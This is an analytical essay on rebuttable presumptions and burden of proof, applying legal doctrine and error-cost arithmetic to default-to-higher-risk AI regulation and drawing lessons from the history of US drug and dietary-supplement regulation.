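# Burden-of-Proof Presumptions in AI Deployment Decisions

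## What a presumption does and when it should favour caution

A presumption is a rule that requires a decision-maker who has established one fact to treat another fact as true. Most presumptions are rebuttable, meaning the assumption stands only until the party it disadvantages shows that it is wrong in the particular case. Courts use presumptions where direct evidence is hard to get, such as whether a letter arrived or a missing person is dead. Regulators use them to decide who bears the burden of proof before a product reaches the public. For example, a drug company must show that its medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

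In recent years governments have written presumptions into rules on artificial intelligence. Under a default-to-higher-risk presumption, a system falls into a stricter legal category if it has a listed use or if its training used a large enough amount of computation. The company that built it or wants to use it may then try to show that it belongs in a lighter category. A regulator applying the presumption can still miss a risk by treating a dangerous system as safe, or impose a needless restriction by treating a safe system as dangerous. Companies may also change what they call a system without reducing its risk, in which case the presumption adds paperwork and achieves little.

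### The parts of a presumption

*Presumptions and Burden of Proof* (Méndez, 2003) works through a dispute under California law over whether two people have a contract. The plaintiff's secretary addressed a letter accepting the defendant's offer, stamped it and dropped it in a mailbox. The defendant says the letter never came, and without its arrival there is no contract. Nobody saw it arrive, but California's Evidence Code presumes that a correctly addressed and properly mailed letter arrived in the ordinary course of mail.

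The trigger, which lawyers call the basic facts, is that the letter was addressed and mailed. The presumed fact is that it arrived. The rebuttal would be evidence that it never came, and the decider is the jury, following the judge's instructions. In an AI rule, the trigger might be a use on an official list, the presumed fact that the system is high-risk, and the rebuttal a set of test results. The decider might be an agency or, under self-classification, the company itself. A burden of proof constrains a party much less when that party judges whether it has met the burden.

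The defendant can challenge the trigger of the letter presumption by getting the secretary to admit to having no memory of the mailing, or he can challenge the presumed fact by testifying that his mailbox stayed empty. Similarly, companies can argue that their system does not fall under the listed use, or concede that it does and show that it is harmless. An argument about the trigger may be honest without containing any information about how dangerous the system is.

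Rebuttal is easy to confuse with two related devices, waivers and conclusive presumptions. A regulator who grants a waiver lets a company skip a duty even though the stricter category still applies. A conclusive presumption cannot be overturned by any evidence. California's law revision commissioners regarded conclusive presumptions as rules of substantive law more than rules of evidence. The same is true of a list of high-risk uses that offers no way to get off it, because the list defines what the law covers.

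"Burden of proof" covers two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decider to consider the question, and a party that fails to meet it loses at that point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decider, and the party carrying it loses if the decider remains unsure. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. American courts use a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) in most civil cases, clear and convincing evidence in some, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal trials. Without the presumption, the plaintiff in the letter case would carry both burdens. He could probably get the question to the jury, since people reasonably infer that posted letters arrive, but the jurors could still find that this one had not.

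### When contrary evidence appears

Lawyers have disagreed for more than a century about what should happen once the defendant swears that no letter came. James Thayer, a law professor writing in 1898, held that a presumption moves only the burden of production. The defendant's denial meets that burden, so the presumption disappears. The judge does not mention it to the jury, and the plaintiff has to persuade them that the letter arrived. Edmund Morgan, another law professor, argued half a century later that this gave presumptions too little effect. If fairness, policy and probability justified making the defendant produce evidence, he argued, they also justified making him bear the risk of failing to convince the jury. They would then find that the letter arrived unless the defendant persuaded them that it did not.

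Under the preponderance standard, the formal gap between these views is narrow. A juror who thinks arrival 60% likely sides with the plaintiff under either rule, and one who thinks it 40% likely sides with the defendant. The rules give different results only when a juror cannot say either way, in which case the plaintiff loses under Thayer's rule and wins under Morgan's. The gap widens when the law also raises the standard of proof. In American patent law, a challenger must overcome the presumption that a patent is valid by more than a bare preponderance, as the treatise section *Federal Rule 301* explains using *Microsoft v. i4i*. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) mentions 75% as a figure that some people loosely attach to clear and convincing evidence. At that level, a juror who thought a patent 70% likely to be invalid would still have to uphold it.

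American federal law nearly adopted Morgan's view for presumptions generally. The Supreme Court sent Congress a draft rule that shifted the burden of persuasion, and its advisory committee objected that Thayer's approach made the effect of presumptions too "slight and evanescent". Congress rewrote the draft to follow Thayer's approach. Under the current *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party that a presumption disadvantages has only "the burden of producing evidence to rebut the presumption", unless another federal statute or rule provides otherwise. Some states differ; the *Indiana Rules of Evidence*, for example, leave the burden of persuasion where it began but give the presumption "continuing effect" after contrary evidence comes in.

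*St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a U.S. Supreme Court case, shows how little a Thayer presumption can do for the party it favours. Hicks had shown enough to raise a presumption that his employer had discriminated against him, and the employer offered another explanation. The trial judge did not believe it, but Hicks still had to prove discrimination because the employer had met its only duty, which was to produce evidence. Courts disagree on how much evidence removes such a presumption. Some accept a scintilla, while others require enough to make the presumed fact no more probable than its opposite.

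California keeps both types, and its way of sorting them is also useful outside the courtroom. Thayer's version covers facts that are probably true and that few people would dispute, such as the arrival of a letter. Morgan's covers presumptions that serve some further policy. For example, a driver who breaks a speed limit meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed must persuade the jury that he took due care. Someone whom nobody has heard from in five years is presumed dead so that the estate can pass to somebody, even though many such people are probably alive. A default-to-higher-risk presumption belongs in Morgan's group. If it moved only the burden of production, a company could file one favourable test result and the regulator would still have to prove danger, roughly as it would with no presumption.

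### Why shift the burden

One reason to presume against a party is that it has the relevant information. California's commissioners justified some presumptions on the ground that the contrary evidence is "so much more readily available" to the party resisting them. This seems to fit AI well, since the developer has the training data, the logs and the internal test results, while an outsider has only the product. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) adds that responsibility may be spread along a supply chain of data collectors, annotators, developers and manufacturers, leaving an injured person little hope of untangling it.

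The same work also shows a limit to the argument. Its case studies, on cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, assume that the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, data and logs. An expert would still have trouble proving a case, because the systems rely on statistical correlations, have opaque inner workings, and can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their training. Some of the information a regulator wants about an AI system is not yet known to anyone. Shifting the burden of proof does not produce that information and only determines who loses while it is missing.

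It may, though, give somebody a reason to find out. The economic version of this idea comes from contract law. When a contract is silent on a point, courts usually fill the gap with the term most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party would dislike, so that this party speaks up and bargains for something else. They called such terms penalty defaults. Their best-known illustration is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a mill stood idle because a carrier delivered a broken shaft late. The court denied the miller his lost profits because the carrier had no way of knowing they were at stake. Under this rule, a miller who could lose an unusually large amount has a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then charge more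 or take more care.

A strict risk category can work in the same way. A company with a safe system wants to leave it, so it has a reason to show its test results. If showing them is easy, silence is also informative, because the companies that stay quiet will tend to be those with bad results. This works only if companies can actually rebut the presumption, and can do so more easily than they can escape the category by other means. A tougher standard also does not always produce more evidence. Kaplow observes that in litigation, a change in the burden can make a party work less, because winning has become easy, or more, because a nearly hopeless case has become winnable. Similarly, a company facing a very demanding standard of rebuttal might run better tests, or might decide that testing is a waste of money.

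The remaining reason concerns the harm that mistakes do. Judges tend to defend the more-likely-than-not rule by saying that an error in favour of one side is no worse than an error in favour of the other. Kaplow thinks 50% appeals largely because it is the only number between 0 and 100 that stands out. Doctors instead compare the harm of treating healthy people with the harm of leaving sick people untreated. They give a harsh cancer treatment only to patients who almost certainly need it, but they may recommend a cheap vitamin to people with a small chance of benefiting. A regulator deciding whether to let something go ahead is in the doctor's position. Kaplow gives the example of a driving examiner, who should want much more assurance before licensing someone to haul hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence.

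### Precaution and the cost of delay

Environmental law also has a tradition of favouring caution. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, the most influential statement of the precautionary principle, is weaker than often assumed. It bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage, but it does not assign the burden of proof. Stronger versions, such as the Wingspread Statement that a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, shift the burden from the public to the proponent of an activity.

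Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the principle to AI, arguing that international law obliges states to act against the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about whether the risk exists. They also record the standard objection, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that strong precaution is paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because every course of action carries some risk of serious harm. For example, banning a new medicine protects people from its side effects but exposes them to the disease. Business groups object more bluntly that holding AI back reduces innovation and that the dangers are speculative.

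Sunstein's objection seems right about any principle that counts the harms of acting but ignores the harms of waiting. It is much weaker against a rebuttable presumption whose strictness depends on both. The harms of waiting are real and should count in deciding how strict the presumption is.

### How sure is sure enough

Let *p* be the probability that a system is high-risk, given everything the regulator knows. If the regulator treats the system as high-risk and it is in fact low-risk, society bears the cost of a needless restriction, C_needless: the compliance work, the delay, and the benefits that people go without in the meantime. If the regulator treats it as low-risk and it is in fact high-risk, society bears the cost of a missed risk, C_missed. Correct decisions serve as the zero point, since only the differences matter. The expected cost of strictness is then (1 − *p*) × C_needless,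 and the expected cost of leniency is *p* × C_missed. Strictness is the cheaper course when

*p* × C_missed > (1 − *p*) × C_needless

which rearranges to

*p* > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the right-hand side is one half, and the rule is the ordinary civil standard. Suppose instead that a needless restriction does 5 units of harm and a missed risk does 50. The threshold is then 5/55, or 9.1%. A regulator who accepts these figures should treat a system as high-risk whenever the probability that it is high-risk exceeds 9.1%, even if it probably isn't.

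The regulator's natural starting point is the base rate, the share of systems in the category that really are high-risk. Suppose it is 30%. Since that is well above the 9.1% threshold, a system about which nothing else is known belongs in the stricter category, and this is the whole case for the presumption. The strength of evidence needed to rebut it is easy to calculate using odds. The odds that the system is high-risk start at 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and the threshold corresponds to odds of 5 to 50, or 0.10. To bring the odds down from 0.43 to 0.10, the company's evidence must be about 4.3 times as likely to come from a low-risk system as from a high-risk one.

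Kaplow's analysis of permission for future conduct gives the same figure. For the harmful cases, he multiplies their number, the probability of the evidence if a case is harmful, and the net gain from stopping one. He does the same for the benign cases, using the net loss from stopping one, and sets the threshold where the two products are equal. With 30 harmful cases at 50 each and 70 benign ones at 5 each, the products are equal when the evidence is 1,500/350, or about 4.3, times as probable in a benign case as in a harmful one.

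Suppose 300 of 1,000 systems are high-risk, and 90% of the low-risk systems pass a safety test. If 21% of the high-risk systems also pass, the ratio is 90 to 21, almost exactly the required strength. Of the 693 systems that pass, 63 (9.1%) are high-risk. Treating the systems that pass as low-risk then brings society's total loss to 3,500, the same as treating all 1,000 as high-risk, so the test provides no benefit. If only 5% of the high-risk systems pass, the total falls to 1,100. The presumption protects against missed risks in both cases, but most of any further benefit depends on the quality of the evidence companies provide.

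Most disputes over whether a presumption is too strict are about the inputs to the formula. With a missed risk weighted at 50 and a base rate of 30%, the default should flip to the lighter category once a needless restriction is weighted above about 21. Someone who thinks that delay keeps a life-saving tool from patients will choose a higher weight than that and oppose the presumption while accepting the formula. A lower base rate can also flip the default. If only 5% of the category is high-risk, the base rate is already below the 9.1% threshold, and the regulator should have to prove danger. A broad trigger that covers many harmless systems therefore weakens the case for the presumption it activates. Some lawyers are uneasy about using base rates in a decision at all. Kaplow answers that leaving them out of decisions about future conduct would be damaging, just as it would be for a doctor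 reading a test result.

Catastrophic stakes can also make a presumption conclusive in practice, even if it is formally rebuttable. If the harm from a missed risk rises from 50 to 5,000, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and the rebuttal evidence must be about 430 times likelier to come from a safe system than from a dangerous one. Probably few tests of an AI system come near that ratio. Companies would then have little reason to spend money on evidence that could not succeed.

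This reasoning does not carry over directly to lawsuits after someone has been hurt. Kaplow argues that a verdict cannot prevent a past act, so the burden of proof in these cases matters because fear of liability deters harmful conduct and chills useful conduct beforehand. The presumptions also take a different form, as in Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The injured person must initially prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused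 the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant may rebut all of these presumptions. Such a case concerns compensation for one person's injury, and the product may have been on sale for years before a judge considers it. A presumption before deployment applies when nobody has yet suffered harm, covers a whole category of systems, and can keep a product from the public or attach conditions to it.

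### What companies do about it

The arithmetic so far assumes that companies apply, submit their evidence and accept the decision. Kaplow's basic model makes similar simplifications, which he acknowledges: a fixed population of applicants, no cost of applying, and perfect enforcement of any refusal. Real companies can respond to a default-to-higher-risk presumption in four ways, and they will tend to choose the cheapest.

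They can comply by accepting the stricter category and carrying out its duties. If the duties work, this lowers the risk from dangerous systems but also burdens safe ones. They can also rebut the presumption, which gives the regulator new information about the system.

A company can escape the duty by renaming a product, rewriting its stated purpose or moving it into a neighbouring category, without changing what the product does. Such relabelling is a form of evasion, meaning any escape from a duty that leaves the risk in place, and it can undo most of a presumption's value. The earlier example of 1,000 systems shows how, if we assume that the duties remove the danger entirely. With no presumption and no tests, the 300 high-risk systems cause society a loss of 15,000. With a presumption that everyone obeys, the loss is 3,500, all of it from needless restriction. If the makers of 200 of the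 high-risk systems relabel their way out, the loss is 13,500. The public then gets about an eighth of the benefit it would get if everyone obeyed, while the companies that do obey carry the same burden as before.

Companies can also choose not to offer the system at all. Kaplow's remarks on application costs suggest which ones would do this. A company weighs the value of permission, discounted by the chance of refusal, against the cost of applying. If an application costs 2 and has an even chance of success, it is worth making only when permission is worth more than 4. The companies that drop out are therefore those with the least to gain privately, which need not be those with the most dangerous systems. A hospital's niche diagnostic tool might disappear while a riskier mass-market product with more revenue goes through the whole procedure.

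## Drug approval in the United States

Before 1938, an American company could sell a medicine without first proving that it was safe or effective. The government could act against a false therapeutic claim only by showing that the seller meant to defraud customers. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that its maker marketed as a cure for diabetes. Some diabetics gave up insulin for it. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized the product in the mid-1930s, the maker presented thank-you letters from customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

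Congress moved the burden of proof onto drug companies in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each after a drug disaster. The 1962 system is roughly what people have in mind when they propose an "FDA for AI". Dietary supplements are a useful comparison because Congress moved the burden for them back to the government in 1994.

### When the regulator says nothing

In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and sold the mixture without testing it on animals or people. It killed more than 100 people. The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act therefore required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before marketing a "new drug", meaning one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for its intended use.

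The application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, though the agency could extend the period to 180 days. Officials who examined the evidence in time could refuse the application because the company had not shown that the drug was safe, but if they ran out of time, the company could start selling it. Junod describes approval as the default position under this law.

In 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin, despite heavy pressure from the company. By late 1961, foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects. The 1938 Act had kept thalidomide off the American market, but it also let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Merrell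 had distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 patients this way, and the FDA identified 17 American cases of birth defects, according to the agency's own history, *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

The Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962 tightened the rules for investigational drugs and reversed the default. A company could now sell a new drug only after the FDA approved it, so a company that heard nothing could not sell. The FDA nominally had 180 days to decide. Companies also had to show by "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked. This requirement came mostly from Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry, where witnesses complained of high prices for drugs of doubtful value, and it had little to do with thalidomide.

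### What counts as proof

"Substantial evidence" is a low standard of proof in American law. A former FDA chief counsel, whom Junod quotes, placed it somewhere between a scintilla and a preponderance. But the 1962 amendments made it difficult for companies to meet by requiring "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. A government lawyer involved in the final negotiations immediately saw how much power the word "adequate" gave the agency. Before 1962, another FDA lawyer recalled, a company doctor would give samples to local physicians, who wrote back that their patients had done well.

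The FDA's 1970 regulations specified the evidence that would replace such letters. A company needed a written plan stating the study's objective, a way of checking that patients really had the condition, and a method of dividing them into comparable groups while minimising bias. It had to explain how it measured and analysed the results, and what it did to keep patients' and doctors' expectations from affecting them. It also had to compare the drug with something: no treatment, a placebo, an existing treatment, or past patients whose disease followed a predictable course. Uncontrolled studies could support an application but could not be the only evidence for it, and the agency would not consider isolated case reports. A company could petition for a waiver of particular criteria if it showed that another method would produce acceptable evidence.

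A control group matters because many patients improve without treatment, and because doctors tend to give an experimental drug to their healthier patients. Even with a control group, chance can make a useless drug look effective. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the usual limit on this error as 2.5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that the drug is better than the control. An ineffective drug therefore passes a single trial about one time in 40. For decades the FDA generally asked for two successful trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that an ineffective drug passes both is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600.

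The figure holds only if the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs five and submits any two that succeed, the chance rises to about one in 170. The regulator therefore also needs to know about the failed trials.

### Old drugs under a new burden

The 1962 amendments also covered most drugs already on the market. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect on evidence of safety, and about 4,000 of these drugs were still on sale, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). Congress gave manufacturers two years to gather evidence of effectiveness. The FDA then hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 expert panels to review the companies' submissions.

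The panels reported on roughly 16,500 claims. According to the Court, 70% lacked substantial evidence, and only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA history gives a lower failure rate for the claims, with 40% of uses falling short of "effective", but a similar result for the drugs, with 12% of about 3,400 formulations working for all their claims. Some companies then produced better evidence. By 1984 the FDA had completed 98% of the review and had judged about a third of the drugs ineffective. According to Junod, more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations were removed from the market.

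Doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years, so the finding that a third of them were useless is strong evidence that ordinary use does not reliably reveal whether a drug works. The review took more than two decades, even though the burden of proof was formally on the companies. A company with a new drug loses money while the regulator deliberates, but a company with a drug already on the market keeps earning it, so manufacturers had a strong incentive to fight each withdrawal.

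Hynson's fight was over Lutrexin, which the company recommended for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. The FDA had told Hynson in the 1950s that its studies did not justify its claims, but had to let the application take effect because the 1938 Act concerned only safety. When the panels asked for evidence, Hynson sent a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The FDA moved to withdraw approval, and Hynson demanded a hearing.

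Hearings on thousands of drugs would have overwhelmed the FDA, so it required manufacturers to submit some evidence of the kind its regulations described before they could get a hearing. This was a heavy burden of production. By the end of 1971 the FDA had disposed of dozens of requests without granting any. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure, but a majority thought Hynson, the maker of Lutrexin, had submitted enough to deserve a hearing. The company still had to persuade the FDA that the drug worked.

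Hynson also argued that the requirement did not apply to Lutrexin because doctors generally recognised it as effective, so it was no longer a "new drug". The Court held that general recognition itself requires at least substantial evidence from controlled studies. Otherwise companies could have used testimonials to avoid the requirement, even though Congress had refused to accept testimonials as proof of effectiveness. The Court also allowed the FDA to apply a single decision to a drug and all its "me-too" copies, provided that each manufacturer had a chance to be heard. Companies sold these copies without applying, relying on somebody else's application. By one estimate there were five identical or similar products for every drug with an application in effect. Together these rulings made it much harder to avoid the burden of proof by disputing a product's category.

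### The drugs that never arrived

The review showed how many ineffective drugs the old rule had let through, but not how many useful drugs the new rule kept from patients, because companies don't submit applications for drugs they decide not to develop. Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate this loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not previously marketed) per year in 1951–62, but only 16.1 per year in 1963–70.

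Some of the fall might have happened anyway, so Peltzman built a model of drug introductions without the amendments. It assumes that companies want a certain number of drug formulas on the market and gradually close the gap between that number and what they already have:

*n*(t) = *k* × [*N\**(t) − *N*(t − 1)]

Here *n*(t) is the number of new chemical entities in year *t*, *N\**(t) is the number of formulas companies want, and *N*(t − 1) is the number developed by the end of the previous year. Peltzman estimated *N\** from past prescription sales and spending on doctors' services. Fitted to data for 1948–62, the model explained 80% of the variation and gave a *k* of 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap between *N\**(t) and *N*(t − 1) each year. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new entities a year. The actual number was 25 a year lower, and Peltzman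 attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

He then examined whether the missing drugs would have been effective. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they learned the truth. He compared demand shortly after introduction with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that ineffective drugs had caused little waste. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, gives the resulting annual figures: about $100 million saved on ineffective drugs, $300–400 million lost through fewer drugs and less information, and $50 million lost through weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

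Peltzman's method is weak because it assumes that doctors learn which drugs work. Seidman notes that a doctor generally cannot learn much from experience without large controlled experiments, relies heavily on manufacturers for information, and does not pay for the drugs. Demand for a useless drug could therefore stay high indefinitely, and Peltzman's method would count the drug as valuable. The review of older drugs suggests that this happened often. However, Peltzman also checked his results against expert evaluations and reached the same conclusion. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that drugs the American Medical Association considered ineffective lost market share over time, and that they made up a slightly larger share of sales after the amendments than before. So doctors learned something, but probably not enough to support an estimate of waste as low as Peltzman's.

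Peltzman's estimate of the fall in innovation is more convincing, though it rests on 15 annual observations and he attributes to the law the effects of everything his model leaves out, such as any caution that thalidomide itself might have caused among companies. A comparison with Britain helps, since a general shortage of scientific ideas should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new entities as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. The model implies a fall of about 66% for the later period. Peltzman argued that the British comparison understates the effect, because British firms also sold in America and would have dropped some drugs that were not worth developing for one market alone.

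The requirement probably prevented or delayed many new drugs, but Peltzman's conclusion that patients lost overall is much less certain. His paper also leaves out the amendments' effects on drug safety, which he examined in a longer study. According to Seidman, officials responded coldly to Peltzman's work and similar evaluations, although Mulligan finds that the White House's *Economic Report of the President* cited Peltzman's work as early as 1975.

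### A different threshold for each disease

A single standard for all drugs may be too strict for some diseases even if it is right on average. Montazerhodjat and Lo apply the previous section's threshold reasoning to drug trials. Approving an ineffective drug exposes people to side effects, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease.

They use American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment to set the harm of side effects at 0.07 per patient for every drug, on a scale where death counts as 1. They calculate the harm of a disease by adding the deaths it causes to the years people live with disability from it, weighted by severity, and dividing the total by the number of people who have it or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They also count harm during the trial, when some patients receive an inferior treatment and everyone else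 waits. They then choose the trial size and approval threshold that minimise total expected harm.

The best error rate for pancreatic cancer is 27.9%, more than ten times the usual 2.5%. For cirrhosis of the liver it is 16.6%. For prostate cancer it is 1.2%, which is stricter than current practice. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

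Under the formula from the previous section, the regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug after the trial if the probability that it works exceeds 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9%. For prostate cancer the threshold is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.05), or 58%. A pancreatic cancer drug could therefore be approved on a result about ten times likelier to come from a useless drug than from a working one. Taking such a drug may be a sensible gamble for a dying patient with no alternative, but many people would hesitate to call the result proof of effectiveness.

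The results also depend on the assumption that half the drugs entering these trials work. If only one in ten did, the best error rate for pancreatic cancer would fall to roughly 8.5% with the same number of patients. A looser threshold could itself lower the share of drugs that work by encouraging companies to test weaker candidates. The calculation counts harm to health but not the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs, which was one of Kefauver's main concerns. These objections do not undermine the case for varying the threshold by disease, which depends only on the premise that a missed cure matters more for some diseases than for others.

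The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials. Erik van Zwet and Witold Więcek helped to write a comment on it, *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026). Using these methods to analyse a trial does not commit the agency to a looser standard for deadlier diseases.

### Approval before the proof is complete

The FDA already relaxes its evidence requirements for serious diseases, mainly by letting companies supply some of the evidence later. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic, a company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that researchers think predicts a benefit patients would notice, such as longer life. The drug can then reach patients earlier, often after a single main trial (BioSpace, *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). The company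 must run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real.

Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to finish its confirmatory trials quickly. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, of which 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. In 35 of those cases, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 cancer approvals from 2013–17 for more than five years. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 remained unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of the 46 cases, so some of the conversions also rested on surrogate endpoints.

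Removing a drug after a failed trial can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, so the agency can make a company start the trial while it still needs approval.

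The FDA does not always use accelerated approval when it accepts a surrogate endpoint. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a study of adult cancer drugs over two decades, which found that most received regular approval for additional uses based on surrogate endpoints. Regular approval does not carry the same duty to confirm the benefit afterwards.

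### One trial by default

On 18 February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and senior official Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would normally require one main trial. Worst Pills, Best Pills, published by the consumer group Public Citizen, quotes the new default as "one adequate and well-controlled study, combined with confirmatory evidence". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) notes that the default applies even to treatments for common diseases. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, an industry column of 3 December 2026, still treats the one-trial standard as current.

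Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, so the legal change is smaller than the announcement might suggest. Practice had also changed. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. The announcement does change the default, since a company previously had to explain why one trial was enough and an FDA reviewer who wants a second will now presumably have to explain why.

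According to BioPharma Dive, Makary and Prasad argued that with modern methods, one high-quality trial can be enough for approval. They also predicted a surge in drug development, but Public Citizen says they cited no evidence for it. Former FDA officials said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that they were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the single-trial policy.

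Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time and passes a useless one 2.5% of the time. If the FDA requires one trial, it approves 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of its approvals are mistakes. If it requires two, it approves 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless one. The second trial stops about 22 useless drugs and loses 9 good ones. Ignoring its cost and the delay, it is worth requiring unless losing a good drug is more than 2.4 times as harmful as approving a useless one. That may well be true for a deadly disease, but it is less likely for a mild condition with good treatments already available. Strong confirmatory evidence would reduce the number of useless drugs approved under the one-trial rule, so the value of a second trial depends heavily on how strictly the FDA judges that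 evidence.

### Supplements and the opposite burden

People who cannot get an approved treatment may turn to a product the FDA has not checked. Mulligan argues that studies of drug regulation are incomplete unless they count this substitution. Dietary supplements are the largest legal alternative in the United States. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can sell a supplement without showing that it is safe or effective. To take one off the market, the government must prove in court that it is unsafe, for instance because it presents a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury when people use it as the label suggests.

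A company using an ingredient that was not on the market before the Act must notify the FDA 75 days before selling the product and explain why it expects the product to be safe. If the agency does not respond, sales can begin, much as they could under the 1938 drug law.

Ephedra, a plant containing the stimulant ephedrine, shows how the government's burden works in practice. Companies sold it for weight loss and athletic performance. In June 1997 the FDA proposed to limit the dose and require warnings, relying largely on reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among users. Congress's audit office concluded in 1999 that these reports were too weak to support the proposed dose limits, and in 2000 the agency withdrew most of the proposal.

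The companies held the best safety information in their own files. Metabolife, a leading seller, told the FDA in 1998 that no customer had notified it of a serious health problem. In 2002 it handed over records of more than 13,000 complaints. Supplement makers had no general duty to report serious harms until Congress imposed one in 2006. The drug law gives companies a reason to collect and disclose safety data, but under the 1994 Act a supplement company's own safety study could help the government's case and could not improve the company's position.

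Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died of heatstroke in February 2003. The FDA announced a ban that December, and it took effect in April 2004. A year later a federal judge in Utah ruled that the agency had not proved that low doses were dangerous. An appeals court reversed that decision in August 2006, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2007, almost ten years after the first proposal.

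The 1994 Act also gives companies a reason to present a drug as a supplement. Which law applies depends heavily on the product's stated purpose. A product marketed to treat high cholesterol is a drug, while one marketed to help maintain healthy cholesterol can be a supplement. In the late 1990s Pharmanex sold Cholestin, a red yeast rice product containing a compound chemically identical to lovastatin, a prescription cholesterol drug the FDA had approved in 1987. The FDA declared Cholestin a drug in 1998, lost in court in 1999, and won in 2001 after an appeal.

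Other sellers hide drugs in products sold as supplements. In *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Warnings*, Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018) found 776 such products in FDA warnings from 2007 to 2016. Most were for sexual enhancement or weight loss, and common hidden ingredients included sildenafil (the drug in Viagra). Fewer than half were voluntarily recalled. The count covers only products the FDA caught, so it doesn't measure what share of all supplements contain drugs.

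A lighter rule for supplements is defensible if most of them are harmless. Vitamin C at ordinary doses probably does not need two clinical trials. But the lighter rule also attracts makers of products like ephedra and Cholestin, who would otherwise have to comply with drug law, and this raises the share of risky products in a category presumed safe.

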